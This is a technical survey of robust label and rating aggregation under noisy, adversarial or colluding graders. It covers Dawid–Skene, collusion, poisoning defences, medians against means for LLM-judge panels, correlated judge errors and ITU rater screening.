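With three labels per item, the adversaries lowered majority vote's score by 4.2 percentage points and Dawid–Skene's by only 0.5. Because there were only twelve graders, each still gave about 375 labels. The adversaries were also mild, since they were right slightly less than half the time. When graders missed valid items more often than they accepted invalid ones, as strict graders do, Dawid–Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points, because it estimates separate error rates for valid and invalid items.

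With three labels per item, a simpler way of learning reliability scored 81.2% on the same data, the same as majority vote. It starts each grader at a weight of 1, adds 0.1 whenever they agree with the weighted vote, subtracts 0.1 whenever they disagree, and keeps the weight between 0 and 2. Graders who agree with the result more often than not drift up to the cap, and agreement is common because each grader's own vote is one of only three that decide the result. Even the adversaries ended with a median weight of 1.9. With seven labels per item, their median weight fell to 0.4 and the rule scored 93.2%.

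### Too few labels to judge a grader

In *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) simulated 100 graders and 1,000 items with two possible labels. They varied the number of items each grader labelled and raised the share of adversaries from 0% to 50%. Honest graders were right about 91% of the time on average, and adversaries about 9%. Dawid–Skene stayed accurate until adversaries made up nearly half the pool when each grader labelled 100 items, but its accuracy was close to chance when each labelled only 2 or 10.

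The reason is partly sampling error. Even if the true labels were known, an accuracy estimate for a grader who is right 90% of the time would typically be off by 3 percentage points with 100 labels and by 9.5 with 10. With two labels, the estimate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a random guesser has a one-in-four chance of looking perfect. The weights magnify these errors, since a vote from a grader with an estimated accuracy of 90% multiplies the odds for a label by 9, and one from a grader at 99% multiplies them by 99.

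In practice the model rates graders by comparing their labels with its own estimates, so a grader who is the only one to label an item automatically agrees with the estimate for that item.

Imamura and colleagues' remedy is to group similar graders. Their worker-clustering model assumes that graders fall into a limited number of types and that all graders of one type share a confusion matrix. Sixty honest graders with ten labels each then provide 600 labels for estimating one set of error rates, which reduces the estimates' typical error from 9.5 points to 1.2. The model still has to identify each grader's group, but this takes far less data than estimating individual error rates when the groups are very different. For example, a grader who is right 91% of the time gets five or more items wrong in only about one of every thousand sets of ten.

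In the simulation, clustering remained highly accurate with 2 and 10 labels per grader. The simulation favours clustering because its graders fall into two sharply different types, while real graders probably vary more continuously. The two-label result is also less impressive than it sounds, because a hundred graders with two labels each produce only 200 labels for 1,000 items, leaving more than 80% of the items with none. About 70% of the items had the same true label, so a rule that always chose that label would score about 70% regardless of the number of adversaries. If the accuracy figures include unlabelled items, even a rule given every grader's type could reach only about 74%.

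Dawid–Skene has performed better on real data with few labels per grader. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) took four crowd-labelled datasets and kept only two randomly chosen labels per item.

| Task | Average labels per grader | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 76.9% | 75.7% |
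| Which of two events came first? | 12 | 78.9% | 84.2% |
| Which meaning does a word have? | 10 | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Is a text positive or negative? | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |

Dawid–Skene was ahead on three of the four datasets and slightly behind on the fourth. Graders overlap more in these datasets than in the simulation, where ten labels per grader meant an average of one label per item. The worst graders in these datasets are also only spammers, and there is no large group who are wrong 91% of the time. As labels per grader decrease, Dawid–Skene therefore seems to lose its advantage first, and to fail badly only when graders overlap little or many of them are adversarial.

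Clustering also helped on some real data. In one dataset, 39 people each labelled the same 108 bird photographs. Majority vote got 26 photographs wrong, Dawid–Skene 17, and clustering with up to ten groups 12. A shortage of labels for some graders can't explain the gain, because everyone labelled every photograph. On a set of dog photographs, Dawid–Skene did slightly better, with an error rate of 16.6% compared with 17.0% for clustering with ten groups.

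Imamura and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a few people labelled many items and most labelled very few, and Dawid–Skene again did poorly. MT-Bench has about 100 labels per grader on average, which may be enough data for a reliability model, though an average can be high even when most graders contribute little. A public leaderboard like 3D Arena, whose median user cast 8 votes, provides very little information about most users' reliability.

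### Three colluders who look like experts

More data does not help when graders collude. Suppose seven people label many items as safe or unsafe. Four are honest, and each is right 80% of the time. The other three aren't trying to be wrong, but they flip one coin for each item and all give the answer it picks.

The colluders' three votes win whenever at least one honest grader agrees with them. The majority vote therefore matches the colluders on 79% of items but each honest grader on only 71%. A reliability model that starts from the majority vote estimates that the colluders are more reliable than the honest graders.

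In the next round it weights everyone accordingly, giving each colluder 1.35 and each honest grader 0.87 on the logarithmic scale. The three colluders' total weight is 4.05 and the four honest graders' is 3.50, so the colluders win even when all the honest graders disagree with them. Over further rounds, the colluders' estimated accuracy rises to 100% and the honest graders' falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

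| The three bad graders | Majority vote is right on | Dawid–Skene is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Flip separate coins | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Share one coin flip | 70.4% | 50.0% |

The outcome depends heavily on how accurate the honest graders are. If they are right 90% of the time instead of 80%, the first majority vote matches each honest grader on 83% of items and the colluders on only 67%. The model then learns to ignore the colluders and labels 97% of items correctly, whereas with 80% accurate graders its labels are about as accurate as coin flips.

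Ueda and colleagues added artificial graders to their four datasets until these graders, who labelled every item, supplied half of all labels. In one experiment each artificial grader answered independently at random, and in the other they all gave the same random answer. Dawid–Skene withstood the independent graders on all four datasets, as did GLAD, a related model that estimates each grader's ability and each item's difficulty. Both models and majority vote lost accuracy sharply on every dataset when the artificial graders colluded.

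A small group of colluders can supply half of all labels. In the sentence dataset, 164 people together had supplied ten labels per item. Ten colluders who label every item supply just as many, although they make up only 6% of the graders.

Ueda and colleagues' countermeasure, inverse propensity weighting, reduces the influence of prolific graders. It divides the weight of each label by the estimated probability that the grader would label the item. Each label from someone who labels everything gets a weight of 1, while each label from someone who labels 5% of items gets a weight of 20. The weighting improved accuracy under collusion for all three rules. It worked because the simulated colluders were far more active than anyone else. A group that spread its labels over many accounts would probably escape it.

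The weighting also penalises accurate graders who label many items. In simulations without colluders, it beat plain majority vote only when the most active graders were less accurate than the rest. That was true of two of the four real datasets, where the correlation between activity and accuracy was about −0.38. In the other two, the correlation was close to zero and the weighting brought little or no benefit. People running a project can't check whether their most active graders are less accurate without knowing the true labels.

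### Malicious graders who earn high weights

Similar problems arise with numerical ratings. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studied rules that average the ratings, giving more weight to graders whose ratings are usually close to that average. The paper tested these rules against malicious graders who know the rule and the honest ratings and want to distort the scores of chosen items.

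One dataset contains ratings of the emotion in short texts, on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the graders were malicious, the squared error on the targeted texts reached 93.69, which means a typical shift of about 9.7 points. This error is measured from the consensus before the attack rather than from the true score.

The shift is still large for so few graders. With a 10% share of malicious graders, each targeted text had one malicious rating and ten honest ones. In a plain average, adding one rating of 100 to ten that average 0 moves the result by 9.1 points, so the reliability weights seem to have given little protection. When 20% of graders were malicious, they received higher weights than the honest graders.

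Fang and colleagues tried two defences. The first sorts each item's ratings from lowest to highest, splits them into four or five groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. With four groups, this amounts to averaging the middle half of the ratings. The second drops the graders whose removal would change the scores most.

Removal and the group-median defence both reduced the damage, and removal worked better. But removal had an unrealistic advantage, because Fang and colleagues gave it the number of malicious graders. Neither defence was safe when a high share of graders was malicious. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious sources, the group-median defence still had a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to a typical shift of 3.8 degrees.

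### Estimating skill from pairs of graders

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, protect the reliability estimates themselves. Their method uses how often each pair of graders agrees. On a two-label task, define a grader's skill as s = 2p − 1, where p is their accuracy. A perfect grader has a skill of 1, a random one 0, and one who is always wrong −1. If two graders err independently and agree on a fraction a of their shared items, then on average

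2a − 1 = s₁ × s₂

Three honest graders are enough to solve for the skills without any true labels. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of each pair's skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives A's skill squared, 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. By the same calculation, B's accuracy is 80% and C's is 70%.

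A table of these products for all pairs is called a rank-one matrix, because each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Colluders break this pattern because two people who always agree have an entry of 1, which would imply that both are perfect graders. But colluders can corrupt only the entries that involve them, so the entries between honest graders stay correct.

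The algorithm uses this to estimate each grader's skill from their partners, the people who labelled some of the same items. For each partner, it calculates one estimate by dividing the pair's entry by the partner's own estimated skill. It discards up to F of the highest and F of the lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for everyone until the numbers settle. It first works with absolute values and restores the signs at the end. A grader who mostly disagrees with honest people gets a negative skill, so their votes count for the opposite label.

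The guarantee requires that no grader has more than F bad partners and that the network of shared items is dense enough to survive the trimming. For randomly assigned items, the tolerable share of adversaries is about 1/(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of graders. This share shrinks very slowly as the pool grows. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it would still be about 16% with ten billion graders, but this figure is only illustrative because the theorem describes what happens as the pool grows without limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the example with three colluders among seven graders.

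In their standard simulation, 20 of 80 graders were adversaries. They were right on only 30% of items and worked in five groups whose members gave identical answers. Each adversary labelled 40% of the items, compared with about 4% for an honest grader, so adversaries supplied about three quarters of the labels. Most rival methods were wrong on more than 60% of items, while the trimming method was wrong on fewer than 20%. It was the only method that coped with up to 28 adversaries, 35% of the pool. Under trimming, each partner contributes one estimate however many items that partner has labelled, so an adversary gains much less by labelling many items.

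Adversaries damaged this method most when they gave identical answers and were right about half the time, like the coin-flippers above. They raised its error to around 35%. Adversaries who were always wrong did no harm, because the method reversed their votes.

Ma and Olshevsky also added simulated adversaries to 17 real datasets. Their method did best on all but one, where the ordinary graders were themselves unreliable. On five of the larger datasets, it could handle around half the graders being corrupted. Other methods were more accurate on some datasets without added adversaries, so the protection can reduce accuracy somewhat when all graders are honest.

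### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

Sudden failure can set in well before adversaries outnumber honest graders. If each item's graders are independent draws from a large pool, majority vote beats a coin flip only as long as the average accuracy in the pool is above 50%. Let honest graders be right with probability p and adversaries with probability q. The average falls to 50% when the share of adversaries reaches

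ε = (p − 0.5)/(p − q)

| Simulation | Honest graders right | Adversaries right | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imamura and colleagues | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| Beskorovainyi | 78% | 42.5% | 79% |
| Burke and Klein (2021) | 60% | 15% | 22% |

The third row comes from *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021), which simulated 40 ordinary graders, 5 experts and up to 40 adversaries. The 60% is for the ordinary graders, who are only a little better than chance. A weighted majority vote, which weights people by how often they have agreed with past results, became less accurate than a plain majority vote when adversaries made up about 30% of the pool. Its weights are never negative, so an adversary who has agreed with 30% of past results still adds 0.3 of a vote to the wrong side. Once the results are often wrong, adversaries agree with them more often and gain weight. Two probabilistic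 methods kept their accuracy up to about 35% adversaries, although their results varied more and more between runs. These methods had the advantage of drawing on the known experts when a label was uncertain.

In *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018) describe the sudden drop as a phase transition. They simulated 20 graders on five datasets and increased the shares of random graders (wrong on 35–65% of items) and malicious graders (wrong on 65–100%).

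| Share of bad graders | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 30–70% | 65–72% | 50–75% |
| Above 70% | 3–11% | 1% or less |

In the middle band, Dawid–Skene's average accuracy is almost exactly 50% on two datasets and almost exactly 75% on the other three. This suggests that individual runs were either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, and that the averages hide an abrupt change from one to the other. An accuracy near zero means the model had swapped the two labels.

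A few trusted labels can prevent the swap. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi's method, ELICE, has experts label a handful of items, scores each grader on those items, and reverses the votes of graders who are mostly wrong. On a dataset of 3,196 chess positions, with more than 70% bad graders, the second version of ELICE reached 98.5% accuracy using eight expert labels.

Results with real people were more modest. Six Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 100 mammograms showed malignant tumours, and four of the six were wrong more than 55% of the time. Majority vote was right on 55% of the mammograms, Dawid–Skene on 70% and the second version of ELICE on 77%. In another task, where all six workers were wrong on 30–50% of items, that version was right on 57% and majority vote on 65%. Eight expert labels are too few to judge such workers, because a grader who is right 60% of the time gets three or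 fewer of eight items right in 17% of cases. ELICE then reverses that grader's votes, although they were better than chance.

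## A judge panel with corrupted scores: averages against medians

Reliability models need many ratings from each grader. A project with only three numerical ratings per item, and no record of which graders tend to be right, can still choose how to combine the ratings. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compares the mean with several more robust rules. Its graders, called judges, are language models, but the mathematics also applies to people.

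### How far bad ratings move the mean

The study uses a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. With probability 1 − ε, a rating is honest, meaning it is right on average but has some random error. With probability ε, it is bad and can take any value. Because ε is the share of bad ratings rather than bad judges, a judge that fails on one item may score the next one properly.

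If θ is the true score and b is the average of the bad ratings, the expected value of a rating is

(1 − ε)θ + εb = θ + ε(b − θ)

Adding graders to a panel doesn't change the expected value of its mean, so the bias stays at ε(b − θ), where ε is the share of bad ratings, b is their average and θ is the true score. If a response deserves a 2 and 10% of ratings are bad 5s, the mean is 0.3 points too high on average.

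Acharya and colleagues conclude that any contamination exposes the mean to unbounded bias, but their proof requires scores without limits. It assumes that one of N judges fails with probability ε, and it moves the mean by B points by placing that judge's bad scores NB/ε points from the truth. Moving a three-judge panel by one point, with a judge who fails on 10% of items, requires bad scores 30 points from the truth. A 1–5 form doesn't allow such scores, so the bias is at most 4ε, or 0.8 points at 20% contamination. It gets that high only if the response deserves a 1 and every bad rating is a 5. A language model writes its score as text, so software could pass on a 33 unless it includes a simple range check.

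### Trimmed means and medians

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. *RoPoLL* describes a variant that drops the ratings farthest from the mean. The share is hard to choose because too small a share leaves bad ratings in and too large a share discards honest ones.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses, used a related rule. Up to five people rated each response, and the developers kept only the three ratings that agreed most. This guards against isolated mistakes but can favor colluding raters. Suppose three honest raters give 2, 3 and 4, and two colluders each give 5. The three closest ratings are 4, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4.67, compared with 3.8 for all five.

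The median is the middle rating, and its breakdown point is one half. The effect of a bad rating depends on which side of the median it falls, not on how far away it is, so a 5 and a 500 on the same side shift the median equally.

### When the median beats the mean

Suppose a response deserves a 3, honest ratings follow a bell curve around 3 with a standard deviation (spread) of 1, and every bad rating is a 5. The panel is large, so random error hardly matters. Half of all ratings lie below the median m, and all of those are honest, so

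(1 − ε) × Φ((m − 3)/spread) = 1/2

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre. With 20% bad ratings, Φ must be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which puts the median 0.32 standard deviations too high. With 40% it must be 0.833, which puts the median 0.97 too high.

| Honest spread | Bad ratings | Error of the mean | Error of the trimmed mean (20% off each end) | Error of the median |
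|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

When honest ratings have a spread of 1, the median is more accurate than the mean at 20% contamination but less accurate at 40%. With a spread of 0.5, it is more accurate at both. The mean's error depends on how far the bad ratings are from the truth, and the median's depends on how much honest graders disagree, so the ratio of that distance to the honest spread determines which is better. The median is better when the ratio exceeds about 1.6 at 20% contamination, or about 2.4 at 40%. A short rating scale limits the distance, so the mean can be more robust on subjective questions, where honest graders differ by a point or more.

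The trimmed mean does badly here because all the corrupted ratings are at the top. Cutting 20% off the bottom removes only honest low ratings, which raises the result. At 40% contamination, about half the corrupted ratings also remain after the cut at the top.

When ratings are whole numbers, the median changes less smoothly than in the table. Suppose honest graders give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in proportions of 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5%, and bad graders again always give 5. In a large panel, the median stays at exactly 3 until bad ratings reach about 29% of the total, then jumps to 4, and at about 47% jumps to 5. The mean rises steadily and is 0.57 points too high when the median first jumps. Averaging the medians over many items smooths these jumps, because they occur at different shares of bad ratings on different items.

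Some of the median's error is unavoidable. Acharya and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of any rule by finding two true scores that can produce exactly the same mix of ratings. With a spread of 1 and 20% contamination, 2.68 and 3.32 are such a pair, because bad graders can add high ratings if the true score is 2.68 and low ones if it is 3.32. Any rule must then give the same answer in both cases and be off by at least 0.32 in one of them. The median's worst error in a large panel is also 0.32, so no rule can offer a better guarantee against bad graders who may give any ratings.

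### Ratings on several criteria

In many evaluations, graders give each response several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness. The simplest way to combine the graders' scores is to take the median for each criterion separately. Alternatively, each grader's scores can be treated together as a single point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the graders' points. With only one criterion, it is the same as the ordinary median.

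In the paper's example, the true scores on two criteria are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a corrupted judge gives (0, 5). Acharya and colleagues argue that taking the median of each criterion separately reveals nothing unusual, because 0 and 5 are both permitted scores. But the straight-line distance between the judge's pair of scores and the true pair is 3.54 points.

With two honest judges added, who give (2, 2) and (3, 3), the mean is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 from the truth. Taking the median of each criterion separately gives (2, 3), which is 0.71 from the truth and matches no judge's scores. The corrupted judge has pushed the result to the lower honest score on one criterion and the higher honest score on the other. The geometric median is about (2.21, 2.79), which is 0.41 from the truth.

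The usual way to find the geometric median is to start from the mean, weight each judge by one divided by their distance from the current estimate, take the weighted average, and repeat. In this example the error falls from 1.18 to 0.80, then to 0.58 and 0.47, and settles at 0.41. Moving the corrupted judge farther out in the same direction would not change the result. But the advantage over separate medians depends on the honest scores. If the honest judges had given (2, 3) and (3, 2), both methods would have returned (2, 3).

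The paper borrows a theorem that limits the damage in general. If all but a share α of the graders are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of it. This bound is 1.11r at α = 30%, 1.34r at 40% and 3.6r at 49%. It grows slowly at first, then without limit as α approaches one half.

### Thirteen judges in panels of three

Acharya and colleagues had 13 openly available models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, score responses from three datasets. The 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2 had human reference ratings from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the 1,000 from UltraFeedback had GPT-4 reference ratings from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The 100 comparisons from HelpSteer3 had a single preference score each, so the geometric median there is the same as the ordinary median.

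The team formed panels of three judges and replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual judges' scores with bad ones.

| Corrupted scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero on every criterion | Mean and geometric median within 0.3 RMSE |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Mean and geometric median within 0.3 RMSE |
| Lowest or highest score, at random for each criterion | Geometric median better from 10% corruption upwards |
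| Random numbers far outside the scale | Mean's RMSE about 10 to 1,000 times as large |

The last row has little bearing on human ratings. In its most extreme case, at 40% corruption on HelpSteer2, the mean had an RMSE of about 4,951 and the geometric median 9.2, on a scale four points wide. Replacing every out-of-range score with the nearest permitted one would have kept both errors at or below 4.

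The test with random extreme scores is more informative because those scores are all permitted. At 30% corruption on HelpSteer2, a panel of three small models had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median, about 19% lower than the roughly 1.45 it had with the mean. The largest single model, with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an RMSE of 1.55 under the same corruption. This comparison is little evidence about the value of model size, because a single judge's corrupted scores can't be offset by scores from other judges.

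Without added corruption, the geometric median's RMSE was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically about 1% higher. When graders' errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of three single scores has a typical error 16% larger than that of their mean. The gap was probably smaller here because judges share many of their errors, which no method of averaging removes.

As a control, the team replaced judges' scores with the true scores plus moderate random noise. All the rules became more accurate as the share of replacements rose, because the noisy scores were closer to the true scores than the real judges' scores were. The mean was slightly more accurate than the medians, as theory predicts for unbiased errors.

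### Two bad judges out of three

A three-judge panel can withstand one bad judge but not two. Suppose the scores are 2, 5 and 5. The response may deserve a 5, with one judge being bad, or it may deserve a 2, with two judges being bad. A rule that uses only these three scores and treats the judges alike must give the same answer in both cases, so if it is right in the first it is wrong in the second. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as the judges' record on other items. If each score independently has a 30% chance of being bad, 21.6% of items will have at least two bad scores.

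The harm done by two bad judges depends on whether they agree. The table assumes that the true score on each of five criteria is 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, and that honest judges always give that score. Errors are RMSEs in points per criterion.

| Bad judges | Mean | Separate medians | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, all zeros or random extremes | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Two, both all zeros | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
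| Two, random extremes | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.79 |

If two of the three judges give only zeros, they form a majority, and both medians equal their scores. The mean still gives the honest judge a third of the weight. Two judges who choose extremes at random rarely agree on all five criteria, so they pull the geometric median in different directions and leave it closer to the honest judge's scores.

This explains the experiments better than the paper does. Under zeros and mirror images, where the gap was small, all corrupted judges give identical scores. Acharya and colleagues instead attribute the small gap to bad scores at the middle of the scale, which leave the mean unchanged. But zero is the bottom of the HelpSteer2 scale, and the gap was larger under random extremes, which do average out to the middle. If honest judges were exactly right, the mean would have the lower RMSE under zeros once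 more than one score in six was bad. The geometric median therefore protects best against bad graders who disagree with one another, and if a majority of graders collude on a score, the geometric median equals that score.

Zeros also occur naturally, because the study's software recorded a zero whenever it could not read a judge's answer. Across the 13 judges, this happened on an average of 0.6% of items in HelpSteer2 and 3.4% in HelpSteer3. Treating such answers as missing would eliminate these zeros.

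### Nine judges can be worth two

When honest graders' errors are correlated, a panel contains less information than its size suggests. If γ is the correlation between two graders' errors, the random error in the mean of N graders is as large as it would be with

N/(1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent ones. This number is the effective panel size. However many graders a project adds, it stays below 1/γ.

Acharya and colleagues estimate the effective size of a three-judge panel at about 1.5, based on how often judges came close to the reference on the same items. They also report correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores and use them to argue that panels larger than three add little. Those correlations overstate how much the judges' errors overlap, since two perfect judges would have perfectly correlated scores and no errors.

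Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of AI judges are correlated. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A judgment counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 people. On the main dataset the average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, and adding more equally correlated models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent.

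The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Replacing the majority vote with Dawid–Skene or accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

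Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On those items, a model's "error" may be the view of a large minority of people, so some of the correlation may reflect real ambiguity. Human graders were still more independent than the models, with effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets.

An aggregation rule that models the correlation between judges may be more accurate. *From Many Voices to One* describes CARE, a method that estimates hidden influences shared by several judges and separates them from the quality of the response. It reduced aggregation error by up to 25% on public benchmarks.

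The median also protects less when judges fail on the same items. If each judge on a three-judge panel gives bad scores on 10% of items, the panel has a bad majority on 2.8% of items when the judges fail independently, but on 10% when all three always fail together.

### Strict judges, lenient judges and a learned rule

The mean can be more accurate than the median when strict and lenient judges offset each other. In Acharya and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated truthfulness 0.80 points below the UltraFeedback reference on average, while Magistral Small rated it 0.40 above and Gemma 4B 0.52 above. If these three formed a panel and had no other errors, their mean would be 0.04 points too high and their median 0.40 points too high.

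A trained rule can correct each judge's scale instead of relying on opposite biases to cancel. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model judges each score one quality of a response, such as truthfulness or conciseness. They then trained a model to predict simulated overall human ratings from the ten scores. A language model produced those ratings by playing 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive.

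On 2,000 responses, the best learned rule explained 57.8% of the variation in these ratings (its R²), while the rescaled mean of the ten judges explained 49.8%. When the team made the judges systematically harsh or generous, the mean's R² fell by up to 40%, while the learned rules stayed fairly stable. If a judge always scores a point too low during training, a rule can learn to add the point back, but it couldn't correct for a judge turning harsh afterwards.

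The learned rules were more vulnerable to bad training ratings. Sprejer and colleagues replaced a growing share of the simulated people with distorted versions. Some rated up to two points too high or too low on a ten-point scale, some added random noise of about three points, and some squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. With 30% noisy raters, R² stayed above 0.50. With 50% shifted or squeezed ratings, it fell below 0.40, and squeezing did the most harm.

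These rules share the mean's weakness because they learn by minimising squared error, which leads a model to predict the average of its training ratings. If 30% of raters are two points too generous, the model learns to score about 0.6 points too high. Squeezing makes a rater strict on good responses and lenient on bad ones, turning a 9 into a 7.4 and a 1 into a 2.6, so a single correction for leniency or strictness can't undo it. Squeezing does preserve each rater's ranking of the responses, so the fall in R² probably overstates the harm to an evaluation meant only to find which system is better.

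## Image-quality ratings: removing suspect graders

Three scores for one answer are seldom enough to tell which judge is wrong. Researchers who study image and video quality have more evidence, because in a typical laboratory test two or three dozen people rate the same images from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They average each image's ratings to get its mean opinion score. They have long removed graders who seem unreliable before averaging, and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes standard screens for doing so. Developers now collect the same kind of ratings for AI outputs and screen them in the same way. *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026) applied an ITU screen called BT.500 to 307,200 ratings of AI-edited images, which removed one grader and about 1.89% of the ratings. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) applied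 it to ratings of 20,000 videos.

### Screens that discard graders

BT.500 counts each grader's extreme votes. If an image's ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a vote is extreme when it lies at least two standard deviations from the image's mean. Otherwise the limit is √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. The screen rejects a grader when at least 5% of their votes are extreme and these votes are fairly evenly split between too high and too low. If P votes are too high and Q too low, the second condition is

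|P − Q|/(P + Q) < 0.3

which means that less than 65% of the extreme votes may fall on one side.

The second condition spares strict and lenient graders, whose extreme votes nearly all fall on the same side. It can also spare graders whose votes are worthless. In a Netflix dataset, a software fault had shuffled four graders' votes among the videos. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, found that all four had enough extreme votes to meet the first condition for rejection, but BT.500 rejected only three because the fourth's extreme votes fell too heavily on one side.

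The same condition may explain an oddity in *MIEScore* (2026), another study of AI image editing. The paper describes the rule as excluding anyone with more than 5% outlying ratings, but reports excluding nobody even though 5.24% of all ratings were outliers. The overall rate can exceed 5% only if at least one grader's rate does, so at least one grader above the stated limit must have been kept.

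BT.500 also needs a fairly large panel. A more extreme rating moves further from the mean but also increases the standard deviation, so with n graders no rating can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For five graders the maximum is 1.79, below the limit of two, so BT.500 can't flag anyone on the panels of three to five graders common in AI evaluation.

The ITU's P.910 standard offers a screen based on the correlation, across all images, between each grader's ratings and the mean ratings. It removes the grader with the lowest correlation if that is below 0.75, recalculates the means, and repeats until everyone left passes. This screen also doesn't remove graders just for being strict or lenient, because adding a constant to all of someone's ratings doesn't change the correlation.

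Two simpler screens are not based on an ITU standard. One uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of votes is. Five votes of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 have an entropy of 0.72 bits, and removing the 1 reduces it to zero. The screen searches for the graders whose removal most reduces the total entropy over all images, but the user has to specify how many to remove.

The other screen discards graders whose mean absolute z-score is more than 1. This score is the average distance, in standard deviations, between a grader's votes and the mean for each image, ignoring direction. A typical grader with normally distributed errors scores about 0.8. Unlike BT.500, this screen counts moderate deviations, so it can catch a grader who is often wrong but never extreme. It can also remove honest graders, since an unbiased grader only 25% noisier than average would reach the limit.

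### Weighting graders by their consistency

Discarding a grader wastes any good votes they gave. Soft weighting keeps everyone but trusts inconsistent graders less. Li and colleagues' model, known as SUREAL after Netflix's software for it, describes a rating as

rating = ψ + Δ + vX

where ψ is the image's true quality, Δ is the grader's bias, v is the grader's inconsistency, and X is random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each grader's weight is 1/v².

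Suppose the model currently estimates the quality of four images as 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a grader rates them 5, 3, 3 and 1. The differences are +1, 0, +1 and 0, and their average, 0.5, is the grader's bias. Subtracting it leaves errors of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. The grader's weight is therefore 1/0.5² = 4. The table adds two less consistent graders.

| Ratings of the four images | Bias | Inconsistency | Weight |
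|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5, 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

To update the fourth image's score, the model subtracts each grader's bias from their vote and takes the weighted average:

(4 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 3)/5.25 ≈ 0.90

The plain average would be 2.0, because the third grader's 3 would count as much as the first grader's 1.

Like the Dawid–Skene model, SUREAL alternates between updating the two sets of estimates. It starts with the plain averages, and on the Netflix data it converged after about twelve rounds.

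The model can estimate each grader's bias only relative to that of the other graders. Raising every image's quality by a point and lowering every grader's bias by a point would fit the ratings equally well, so Li and colleagues assume that the biases average zero. If a fifth of the graders are lenient by one point and all graders are equally consistent, SUREAL's scores and the plain average are both 0.2 points too high.

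A single weight per grader also cannot account for someone who may judge some images well and others badly. *Subjective Media Quality Recovery from Noisy Raw Opinion Scores* (Altieri, Fotio Tiotsop and Valenzise, 2024) instead presents ESQR, a method that weights individual ratings. The more surprising a rating is, given all the ratings of that image, the less weight it gets.

### What happens when graders' votes are scrambled

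Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, reproduced the effect of Netflix's software fault by shuffling more graders' votes on purpose. They tested an earlier model that also estimated how hard each video was to judge. As the number of affected graders grew, the model's scores changed much less than the plain average or the averages taken after hard screening. But the model had no advantage when they replaced randomly chosen votes across the whole panel, because every grader then became unreliable to about the same degree. The weights were therefore similar, and the result was close to a plain average.

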